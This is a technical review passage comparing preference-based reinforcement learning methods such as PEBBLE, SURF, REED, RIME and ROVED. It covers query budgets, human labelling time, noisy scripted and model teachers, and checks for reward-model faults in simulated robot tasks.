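Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 queries on each locomotion task, and claim only for 1,400 that it performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, their version of Christiano's method, had 1,400 or 2,100 queries and performed worse than an agent that learned from the true reward with the same on-policy algorithm. Each method needs its own true-reward agent for comparison because the two learning algorithms perform differently even with a perfect reward.

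PEBBLE needed at most 1,400 queries to reach its ceiling and Preference PPO needed more than 2,100, so PEBBLE saved at least a third of the queries. The saving could be much larger, but measuring it would require giving Preference PPO more queries until it caught up.

Manipulation took more feedback, with budgets of 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 queries for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. PEBBLE matched the true-reward agent on all six tasks and beat Preference PPO, which had a similar or larger number of queries. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE 10,000 or 20,000 queries on Meta-World and 500 to 2,000 on the Control Suite.

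The smallest budgets were for new behaviours that the authors themselves taught. A cart learned to swing a pole with 50 queries, Quadruped learned to wave a front leg with 200, and a one-legged hopper learned a backflip with 50. Christiano's team had used 900 for a backflip. A backflip has no agreed score, so this comparison is weaker than those with a true reward.

### SURF's results

Park and colleagues gave SURF and PEBBLE the same number of queries on six Meta-World tasks. SURF did better on all six and matched an agent trained on the true reward on four. In their most striking example, SURF succeeded about 100% of the time after a few hundred queries, while PEBBLE succeeded about 50% of the time. The task must be window opening, which had 400 queries, because they list budgets of 2,000 or more for the other manipulation tasks.

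On locomotion tasks, SURF significantly improved on PEBBLE with budgets of 100 or 1,000 queries. Park and colleagues don't claim that SURF matched the agent trained on the true reward on these tasks, so their results don't show that SURF achieves with 100 queries what PEBBLE achieves with 1,400.

### What a budget costs in human time

PEBBLE's human teachers saw each segment as a one-second clip, so the clips for 1,400 queries take about 47 minutes to watch. Adding time to decide and click, at the pace of Christiano's contractors, gives a more realistic estimate:

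| Queries | Watching only | Answering, at 3 to 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 minutes | 2.5 to 4 minutes |
| 100 | 3.3 minutes | 5 to 8 minutes |
| 400 | 13 minutes | 20 to 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 33 minutes | 50 to 83 minutes |
| 1,400 | 47 minutes | 70 to 117 minutes |
| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 8 to 14 hours |
| 50,000 | 28 hours | 42 to 69 hours |

A person can answer 100 queries in a few minutes, but 1,000 would take most people about an hour, not the "only few human minutes" that Park and colleagues claim for both. Answering all the queries in the largest manipulation budget would take more than a working week, so PEBBLE's results with that budget are practical only with a scripted teacher.

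The teacher also has to wait between sessions. With 100 queries on Walker, each session has ten questions and takes less than a minute, and the robot then practises for 20,000 steps before the next session. The figures in the table don't include this waiting time.

A budget of 1,400 queries is also large compared with how much the robot has moved. By the last of ten sessions on Walker, the robot has taken about 190,000 steps, or 63 minutes of movement at 50 steps per second. The teacher has watched 47 minutes of clips, some of which may overlap. With a budget of 100 queries, the teacher watches a little over three minutes.

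### Testing the sixfold saving on window opening

Park and colleagues say that PEBBLE needs about six times as many queries as SURF to learn to open a window as well as an agent trained on the true reward. They compare the 400 queries they used for SURF with the 2,500 that Lee and colleagues had reported for PEBBLE.

But the clips in the two papers had different lengths. PEBBLE's manipulation clips had 10 steps, and SURF's had 50, or 60 counting the extra steps that SURF stores for cropping. The total number of steps in the clips is therefore similar:

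$$\text{PEBBLE: } 2{,}500 \times 2 \times 10 = 50{,}000$$

$$\text{SURF: } 400 \times 2 \times 50 = 40{,}000 \quad\text{or}\quad 400 \times 2 \times 60 = 48{,}000$$

Measured this way, SURF saves only 4% to 20%. This understates the saving in human time, because every query also takes time to decide, whatever the clip length. Suppose the clips play at 50 steps per second and the teacher sees 50-step clips from SURF:

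| Deciding time per query | PEBBLE, 2,500 queries | SURF, 400 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.25 |
| 1 second | 58 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.9 |
| 3 seconds | 142 minutes | 33 minutes | 4.25 |

If a person takes one to three seconds to decide, a SURF query takes three to five seconds in all, the same as in Christiano's experiments. The person's total time would therefore fall by a factor of about three or four, assuming the two clip lengths are equally easy to judge. A 10-step clip lasts only a fifth of a second at this speed, so a person would probably need to see it slowed down or repeated, which would make the reduction larger.

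The ratio may also overstate the saving, because 2,500 was the smallest budget that Lee and colleagues listed for this task, and PEBBLE might have succeeded with fewer queries. The two experiments chose and scheduled their queries differently. PEBBLE used entropy sampling and made 64 queries every 2,400 steps, reaching 2,500 in a little under 100,000 steps. SURF used ensemble disagreement and made 10 queries every 5,000 steps, reaching 400 in about 200,000 steps.

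The comparison inside the SURF paper avoids these problems. Park and colleagues reran PEBBLE with 400 queries, 50-step clips, and the same selection rule and schedule as SURF. SURF's success rate at opening a window was about 100%, against 50% for PEBBLE. Longer clips can't explain the difference, because both methods used clips of the same length. The result shows that PEBBLE needs more than 400 such queries to open a window reliably, but not how many more. Finding the real ratio would require running PEBBLE with 50-step clips at several query counts between 400 and 2,500.

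### Whether SURF trained its reward model for longer

The same-budget comparison may also be flawed. In the commands that Park and colleagues published, the reward_update setting is 20 times as high for SURF as for PEBBLE on Walker, and twice as high on the hammer task. This difference may explain part of SURF's lead, depending on what the setting does.

The instructions for SURF's code and for the code it builds on, B-Pref by Lee and colleagues, don't define this setting. Its name suggests the number of rounds of reward-model training after each feedback session. That reading fits *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), which uses many of PEBBLE's settings and trains its reward models for 10 epochs (passes over the data) at each update.

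Even on this reading, the amount of training is unclear. If the setting is a fixed count, SURF's reward model trained for 20 times as many rounds on Walker. If it is only an upper limit, and training stops once the model predicts the teacher's labels well, the difference could be much smaller. Each round may also take more computation in SURF, which adds four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

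So extra training could plausibly explain part of SURF's lead on Walker, but the commands alone aren't enough to establish this. It is a weaker explanation on the hammer task, where the setting differs by only a factor of two.

### REED's claim of a tenfold saving

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, ran both methods again while testing their own extension of PEBBLE, called REED. Like SURF, REED uses unlabelled experience, but it doesn't guess what the teacher would say. Its reward model first learns to predict what the robot's actions do:

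1. A network converts each state and action in the replay buffer into a list of numbers.
2. From that list, a second, simple network predicts a similar description of the next state. This needs no labels, because the buffer already holds the state that followed.
3. A final layer turns the same list into a reward, and the teacher's comparisons train it with the usual preference loss.

The second step has two versions. In the distillation version, training brings the prediction closer to the description of the actual next state. In the contrastive version, training also makes the prediction usable for identifying the actual next state among a set of candidates.

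Metcalf and colleagues ran each method ten times per setting with an error-free scripted teacher. They divided the agent's return by that of the true-reward agent at each point in training, then averaged these ratios. A score below 1 can therefore mean slow learning as well as a poor final result. In this table, MRN is the extension of PEBBLE that takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward model:

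| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
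| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Press a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Failed | 0.49 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.59 | Failed | 0.65 |
| Sweep into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | Failed | 0.21 |
| Sweep into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.28 | Failed | 0.47 |

The REED paper claims that REED with 50 labels performs as well on the three locomotion tasks as existing methods do with 500. The table only partly supports this. On Quadruped, REED's distillation version scored 0.65 with 50 labels, ahead of PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500 but behind SURF's 0.80. On Walker, the better version of REED scored 0.66 with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.74 with 500. On Cheetah, REED scored 0.70 and PEBBLE 0.86 with the same numbers of labels. The abstract also says REED recovered 83% of the true-reward performance on Quadruped with 50 labels, but the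 table gives that figure for MRN.

With 50 labels, REED scored at least 0.6 on Walker and Cheetah, while PEBBLE scored 0.35 or less. REED's gains were smaller in Meta-World, where consecutive states are so similar that the distillation version could meet its training goal by giving every state the same description, which is useless for predicting rewards. The contrastive version was more reliable because its training goal requires different states to have different descriptions.

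### What SURF saves in these runs

SURF averaged 0.55 over the ten settings and PEBBLE averaged 0.46. To convert this lead into queries, assume that PEBBLE's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget between the two budgets tested. On Walker, PEBBLE would then reach SURF's 50-query score at

$$50 \times 10^{(0.47-0.21)/(0.74-0.21)} \approx 155 \text{ queries}$$

That is a saving by a factor of 3.1. The same calculation at the smaller budgets gives 3.6 for Quadruped, 2.5 for Cheetah, 2.9 for sweeping and 1.2 for pressing a button. These are rough estimates from two points per task, but about three is a more believable general figure than six for SURF with few labels.

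SURF's advantage over PEBBLE disappeared as the query budget grew. With 50 queries, SURF averaged 0.50 over the three locomotion tasks and PEBBLE averaged 0.31. With 500, SURF averaged 0.71 and PEBBLE 0.72, because a large loss on Cheetah offset SURF's gain on Quadruped. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that SURF helped most at the smallest budgets, though in their own tests on Walker it never fell behind PEBBLE.

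The QPA and SDP experiments also included both PEBBLE and SURF. SURF did better than PEBBLE on Walker in both sets of experiments, though only slightly in the SDP ones. On Cheetah and Quadruped, SURF did better in the SDP experiments but worse in the QPA experiments. Park and colleagues tested SURF's settings almost entirely on Walker, so those settings may suit Walker better than other tasks.

### A comparison that SURF loses

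Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, found SURF behind PEBBLE on average in both groups of tasks. Their own method, STAR, combines label smoothing with a conservative value estimate, as SEER does. They ran every method five times with correct labels. The budgets were 100 queries for Cheetah, pressing a button and opening a window, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for sweeping. These are the average scores as a fraction of the true-reward agent's:

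| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three locomotion tasks | 0.704 | 0.550 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| Three manipulation tasks | 0.358 | 0.309 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Several of these budgets are very small, which is where SURF ought to do best. Its poor results may be due to the amount of reward training. Bai and colleagues say that all methods shared the same settings except for method-specific components, and they list a "reward update" of 200 for PEBBLE and STAR. If SURF also used 200, then on Walker it had a fifth of the value in its published command, while PEBBLE had four times the value in its own. Metcalf and colleagues, by contrast, say they kept the settings from each method's original paper, and SURF did better on average in their tests.

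One would expect this pattern if extra reward training explained part of SURF's original lead. The pattern doesn't prove this, because the two studies also used different budgets and measures, and neither varied this setting alone for SURF and PEBBLE.

Inflated value estimates may be another reason. On Cheetah, Bai and colleagues compared each agent's predicted values with the returns it earned. The predictions were 32% too high for SURF, 25% for MRN and 7% for STAR. An agent that overestimates the value of its actions this much can settle on poor ones. SURF's weak results on Cheetah in two of the other re-runs fit this explanation, but Bai and colleagues don't give a figure for PEBBLE, so it's unclear whether SURF makes the problem worse.

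Their tests also give more direct evidence on label smoothing than the SEER or B-Pref experiments. Adding smoothing alone to STAR's base method raised the Cheetah score from 492 to 580 and the success rates from 10% to 41% at opening a window and from 42% to 51% at sweeping. Smoothing seems to help when the labels are correct but few, probably by reducing overfitting.

### Where the two methods stand now

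PEBBLE is still a common starting point for new methods. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends it to learn from several teachers at once, and tests budgets of 500 to 5,000 comparisons on Walker. *PRIMT* (2025) builds every method it compares on PEBBLE and allows up to 20,000 labels on 100-step segments. A person would need about 22 hours to watch that many clips at 50 steps per second, but *PRIMT* gets its feedback from foundation models.

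SURF appears less consistently than PEBBLE as a baseline. *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes new ways to choose queries and explore, compares its method with PEBBLE, MRN, RUNE and QPA, but not SURF. *PB²* (2025), which trains a population of agents to get more varied clips, also compares against PEBBLE but not SURF. *Residual Reward Models* uses SURF both as a baseline and as a method to build on. These papers aren't a systematic sample, but they suggest that researchers treat PEBBLE as the standard baseline and SURF as one of several optional ones.

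Papers introducing newer methods report that they beat both PEBBLE and SURF. Those results probably overstate the newer methods' advantage somewhat, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's. The same applies to SURF's original comparison with PEBBLE. For someone who can make only 50 or 100 comparisons, SURF is worth trying on top of PEBBLE, particularly for a task like Walker. With 500 or more, the re-runs give no clear reason to expect SURF to improve on PEBBLE in locomotion tasks, and the best choice may depend on the robot.

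## When the teacher errs, and how to check the result

Most of the savings reported so far come from experiments with a scripted teacher that never makes a mistake. People make mistakes, and PEBBLE's performance can collapse when a fifth of the answers are wrong.

### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues built scripted teachers that know the task's true reward *r* but use it imperfectly. A teacher first gives each clip a score:

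$$G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

It then prefers σ¹ with probability

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G^1 - G^0)}}$$

and finally reverses its answer with probability ε. The number β sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher score. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip, and at very large β the higher score always wins. Here γ has nothing to do with the agent's discount factor. A value below 1 makes the teacher pay less attention to the start of the clip.

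| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Random | β = 1 | Errs often on close pairs and seldom on lopsided ones |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one correct answer in ten, on any pair |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Skipping | Threshold of 10% of the agent's average reward | Declines pairs in which neither clip earns much |
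| Tie-giving | Same threshold | Calls nearly equal clips equal |

With γ at 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight, and the first step carries less than 1% as much weight as the last step.

For a given β, the random teacher's error rate depends on the scale of the task's reward. On Walker, an average difference of 0.04 per step adds up to 2 over a 50-step clip, and the teacher picks the worse clip 12% of the time. On Meta-World, where rewards run up to 10 per step, a difference of 0.4 per step adds up to 10 over a 25-step clip, and the teacher errs about once in 22,000 answers.

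Each teacher has only one fault, so the cause of any loss of performance is clear, but a real person may be both careless and short-sighted.

### What wrong answers do to PEBBLE

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE and Preference PPO often performed poorly with the mistaken and random teachers, but they show the results only as charts. Cheng and colleagues give numbers for PEBBLE as the share of reversed answers rises. These are averages over five runs:

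| Task | Queries | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 500 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped, walk | 2,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

(The scores without errors come from a separate experiment, presumably with the same budgets.)

An error rate of 10% cut Quadruped's score by more than half but did little harm to button pressing. At 20%, success at button pressing fell sharply too. Asking more questions helped only on some tasks. With 30% errors, doubling the budget raised Walker's score from 230 to 431, but it raised Quadruped's only from 125 to 165 and the success rate at button pressing only from 18% to 22%.

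The short-sighted teacher reduced performance much less. With this teacher, PEBBLE scored 763 on Walker and 623 on Quadruped, and it nearly always succeeded at the button-pressing task. In steady walking, the end of a clip usually looks much like the rest, so judging by the end may seldom change the teacher's answer.

### RIME's filter

RIME, the extension of PEBBLE by Cheng and colleagues, tries to find the wrong answers and keep them out of training. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. An answer that still has a high loss after some training is therefore suspect. At each update of the reward model, RIME does the following:

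1. It computes the preference loss of every stored answer.
2. It trains on the answers whose loss is below a lower threshold.
3. It reverses the answers whose loss is above 6.9, and trains on them too. A loss that high means the model gave the teacher's choice a probability below one in a thousand.
4. It leaves out the rest for now. They stay in storage and can return at a later update.

The lower threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least e^−ρ, so a reversed answer has a probability of at most 1 − e^−ρ. Its loss is therefore at least

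$$-\log(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.5, a reversed answer has a loss of at least 0.93. RIME has no record of which answers are correct, so it sets ρ to the largest loss among the answers it trusted at the previous update. It also adds a margin, because correct answers can have high losses when the robot's behaviour is new. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and later falls to one.

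Cheng and colleagues ran each method ten times at each of five error rates, the highest being 30%. These are the averages over all five:

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah, run | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped, walk | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Press a button | 50% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep into a hole | 19% | 16% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 42% |

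RIME did best on every task except Cheetah, where it matched PEBBLE. SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, and the gap was largest on Walker, the task where SURF does best when the answers are correct. SURF's pseudo-labels come from a reward model that has learned from the wrong answers, so they can spread those errors to pairs nobody has judged.

Simpler remedies had mixed success. When 30% of the teacher's answers were wrong, dropping up to 30% of the answers, starting with those with the highest loss, raised PEBBLE's success at pressing a button from 22% to 74%, close to RIME's 80%. On Walker, it raised the score from 431 to 572, compared with 741 for RIME. Label smoothing made almost no difference.

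RIME still needs more queries as the error rate rises. With 500 queries on Walker, it scored 909 at 10% errors and 493 at 30%. At 45%, it scored 313 even with 10,000 queries.

A filter based on the model's own predictions can also reject the answers that would help the model most. RIME's lower threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on button pressing, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. By then, RIME was ignoring most answers that contradicted the model. If the reward model wrongly scores crouching 7 higher than walking, and the teacher correctly chooses walking, RIME will reverse the answer. The filter therefore depends on having a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME trains the model on the novelty reward during exploration. On Walker with 30% errors, the two thresholds alone raised the score only from 431 to 457, the early training alone raised it to 483,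 and both together raised it to 741.

### Errors that depend on what the clips show

The mistaken teacher is as likely to confuse a walk with a fall as to confuse two nearly identical walks. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain kinds of clips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, tests several such patterns at error rates from 10% to 40%:

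- **Similarity.** The teacher errs more often when two clips have similar states and actions. In another version, a neural network first compresses the clips and the program compares the results.
- **Magnitude.** Errors depend on how much the force from the motors differs between the clips, since violent movements can look unstable.
- **Margin.** The teacher errs on the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest.
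- **Hybrids.** These combine margin with similarity or magnitude.

These are the average scores over five runs with 30% errors:

| Errors fall on | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, RIME | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, RIME | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair equally | 535 | 363 | 466 | 473 | 130 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 361 | 517 | 399 | 381 | 136 | 214 |
| Clips that differ in force | 209 | 625 | 307 | 440 | 127 | 216 |
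| Pairs with a small margin | 280 | 498 | 322 | 182 | 146 | 195 |
| Similar clips with a small margin | 391 | 369 | 514 | 295 | 154 | 156 |

RIME's filter can miss a teacher's error when the model predicts similar rewards for the two clips. If the model puts the better clip ahead by only 0.2, a reversed answer has a loss of 0.80, which is below Walker's threshold of 0.97, so RIME keeps it. If the model puts the better clip ahead by 5, the same mistake has a loss of 5.01, and RIME leaves it out. Errors on close pairs are also harmful because two clips with similar predicted rewards may differ greatly in true reward. The model depends on the teacher's answers for these pairs, and entropy sampling favors them.

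The teacher's errors do less harm when the two clips are similar, since confusing similar gaits hardly changes which behaviour the agent learns. With 40% of labels wrong on Walker, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when all pairs were equally likely to be mislabelled.

The paper's abstract states that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. That conclusion compares RIME with the best of three other methods (PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE) in each setting, which gives the others three chances to win. In the paper's tables, RIME scored higher than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 locomotion settings and 39 of 48 Meta-World settings, but in only 10 of 28 Cheetah settings. These counts leave out uniform errors and an artificial pattern designed to defeat RIME's filter. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the filter still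 seems to help more often than it hurts.

RIME's advantage under uniform errors was less reliable than the original results suggested. On Walker with 1,000 queries and 30% errors, Cheng and colleagues reported 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE, but the 2026 runs gave 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. The two sets of results agreed much better on Quadruped.

In the 2026 study, the researchers also tried leaving the most similar pairs out of training as a remedy for errors on similar clips. This worked better than RIME on Walker when they knew the error rate and could leave out the right share. People would rarely know a real teacher's error rate, but they can let the teacher skip pairs that look alike.

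### Trials with people

PEBBLE's trials with human teachers are more demonstrations than measurements. The pole swing, leg wave, backflip and two-legged walk took 50 to 200 queries each and at most an hour of human time. Lee and colleagues also obtained variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction, so the teachers' answers clearly steered the behaviour.

But the authors did the teaching themselves, and they knew how the reward model learns and what kind of answer would help it. They present the results as pictures and videos, without scores. The trials show that an expert can teach these behaviours in a few minutes of comparisons, but leave open whether a newcomer could.

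Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE using five students from unrelated fields as teachers. They told the students only that the hopper should do backflips, and collected 100 answers per method in sessions of ten. The program mixed clips from a RIME run and a PEBBLE run, so the students didn't know which method they were teaching. Labelling took about five minutes, or 20 with the waiting time. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE, and the hopper trained with it learned to do several backflips in a row.

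The students' answers disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward nearly 40% of the time. It is surprising that 100 such answers were enough, because RIME had struggled on Cheetah with 40% random errors, even with 10,000 queries. Perhaps most of the mistakes were on close pairs, where they do little harm. Or perhaps many weren't mistakes, because the students valued something in a backflip that the formula doesn't measure.

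A drone experiment supports the second explanation. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues taught a simulated drone to fly powerloops (continuous vertical loops). Their hand-written reward agreed with human choices only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The other 39% probably shouldn't be counted as human errors, since the aim was to capture style that the hand-written reward misses.

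The drone learned with Preference PPO, not PEBBLE, though training began with the same novelty reward. Merk and colleagues changed the reward model to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each step. Adding these up gives each clip a total mean *m* and a total standard deviation *s*, and the preference predictor becomes

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \Phi\left( \frac{m^1 - m^0}{\sqrt{(s^0)^2 + (s^1)^2}} \right)$$

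where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.92. If both are 3, it falls to 0.68, so the model can rank one clip higher and still treat the teacher's answer as uncertain. With 1,000 scripted answers, the changed method reached 88.4% of the performance of a drone trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for ordinary Preference PPO.

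A person then gave 1,000 answers in place of the scripted ones, and the resulting policy flew the manoeuvre on a real drone without further training. This is good evidence that behaviour learned from comparisons can work outside a simulator. But all the learning took place in simulation, and the PEBBLE and SURF experiments include no physical robot.

The other trials with people were also small. Muslimani and Taylor had 16 participants teach two very simple tasks, and Hu and colleagues used two teachers, both from the research team.

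### Cheaper teachers that make more mistakes

A program that analyzes images can answer far more questions than a person, but less accurately. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVED, a method built on PEBBLE that combines such a program with a more accurate but more expensive teacher.

ROVED's automated teacher is a vision-language embedding model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting description are close together. ROVED measures how close each image in a clip is to a description such as "open the door", adds up the results, and picks the clip with the higher total. On their own, these judgements were too crude to train a successful policy on most of the tasks.

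ROVED therefore passes the embedding model's answers through RIME's filter. The filter accepts answers that the reward model rates as plausible and reverses those it rates as almost impossible. The rest are uncertain, and ROVED sends some of those pairs to the teacher. In each session, the embedding model labels 128 pairs and the teacher is asked about at most 32. The teacher's answers also train two small layers added to the embedding model, which learn at the same time to infer the robot's action from consecutive images.

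On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many answers from the teacher in most cases. It needed 63.5% fewer for pressing a button, 66.6% fewer for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When Ghosh and colleagues reused the adapted embedding model from a related task, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer answers on the new task. The largest reduction was from 25,000 answers to 2,500, which presumably leaves out the answers used on the earlier task.

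A person who takes three to five seconds per answer would still need two to three and a half hours to give 2,500 answers. The paper describes no trial with a human teacher. In one experiment, the expensive teacher was Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model that took about five seconds per question. ROVED halved the number of questions.

An embedding model's mistakes also depend on what the images show, so some will have small margins and pass through the filter. In one test of ROVED, sending randomly chosen pairs to the expensive teacher worked reasonably well, but sending the uncertain pairs worked better, so the filter still finds useful questions.

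Models that answer in words can make similar errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an older family of models that read images, to compare pictures of a pole balanced on a cart. The smallest model got 46% of its answers wrong, but the agent still learned because most of the mistakes involved nearly identical pictures. With the same share of random errors, the agent failed completely. In a harder task, getting a ball into a goal, even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time, and no agent succeeded. In one mistake, a model overlooked a ball that was already in the goal.

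### Checking a finished run

Someone teaching a new behaviour usually has no true reward to measure the result against, but five checks can reveal different faults in a run.

**Held-out answers.** Testing the reward model on answers it hasn't trained on reveals overfitting. With a budget of 100 queries, setting 30 aside would leave only 70 for training, but each new batch of answers can serve as a test before the model trains on it. Merk and colleagues do this before every update, then reset the reward network that did worst. Pairs chosen for disagreement or entropy are harder than average. Only random pairs give a fair estimate of accuracy, so each batch should include some.

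The teacher's own errors limit the score. If the model is right with probability *a* and the teacher errs at random with probability ε, they agree with probability

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon$$

If the teacher errs on 10% of answers, a perfect model agrees with the teacher 90% of the time. If the teacher errs on 40%, a perfect model agrees 60% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time agrees 56% of the time, a difference too small to detect with a few dozen answers. Asking some questions twice lets us estimate the error rate ε, because the two answers should match 82% of the time if ε is 0.1 but only 68% if it is 0.2. Neither test reveals a consistent bias, because a teacher who always prefers the slower gait, for example, will give matching answers that the model predicts well.

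A useful check on SURF is the share of unlabelled pairs that pass the confidence threshold and so receive pseudo-labels. If almost none pass, the pseudo-labels contribute almost nothing, and any real benefit has to come from cropping. If nearly all pass after the teacher's first ten answers, the model is probably overconfident. The teacher can then judge a random sample of the accepted pairs to find confident mistakes that disagreement sampling would miss. At a threshold of 0.99, a model with accurate confidence should be wrong on fewer than 1% of these pairs. It would then disagree with the teacher on two or more pairs in a sample of 20 less than 2% of the time, so that many disagreements suggest the model is overconfident, unless the teacher made a mistake.

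In a benchmark task, the true reward is known, so plotting it alongside the predicted reward for the same episode shows where the two differ. For example, the predicted reward might be high when a gripper closes on nothing. Only the shapes of the curves matter, because comparisons don't fix the level of the predicted reward and tanh limits its range. Lee and colleagues made such plots for PEBBLE in B-Pref and found that the two rewards matched reasonably well. But they used episodes from the policy that PEBBLE had just trained, so the plots don't show how the reward model scores behaviour that this policy never tries.

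Watching the robot reveals reward exploitation, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way nobody intended. Walker's one-legged gait earned the maximum score from the hand-written formula, so a plot of that reward would not have shown the problem. Watching whole episodes from several starting positions helps, because a one-second clip can't show that a robot is walking in circles. Someone other than the teacher should watch too, since the teacher may have got used to an odd gait.

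The last check is to freeze the reward model and train a new policy on it from random weights. This takes none of the teacher's time and reveals a reward that worked only for the policy trained alongside it. The original policy learned from a series of reward models, and each round of the teacher's answers corrected the faults that policy had just exposed. A new policy may find faults that no answer corrected, as happened in the Atari games where Ibarz and colleagues tried this. Lev McKinney and colleagues studied this failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using small tabular problems and continuous-control tasks. They found that its severity can depend on the reward model's design and on which behaviour the training data contains, and they called for more tests of this kind. DAPPER comes close to running the test throughout training, because it starts a new policy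 each time the reward model changes.

If the new policy fails, its predicted reward helps explain why. If the predicted reward is high but the behaviour is bad, the policy has exploited an error in the reward model. If the predicted reward is low, the policy never found the behaviour the model rewards, perhaps because it explored too little. Either way, someone who needs only the original policy can still use it. The failure matters more to anyone who wants to reuse the reward model for a different robot or keep training after the questions have stopped.
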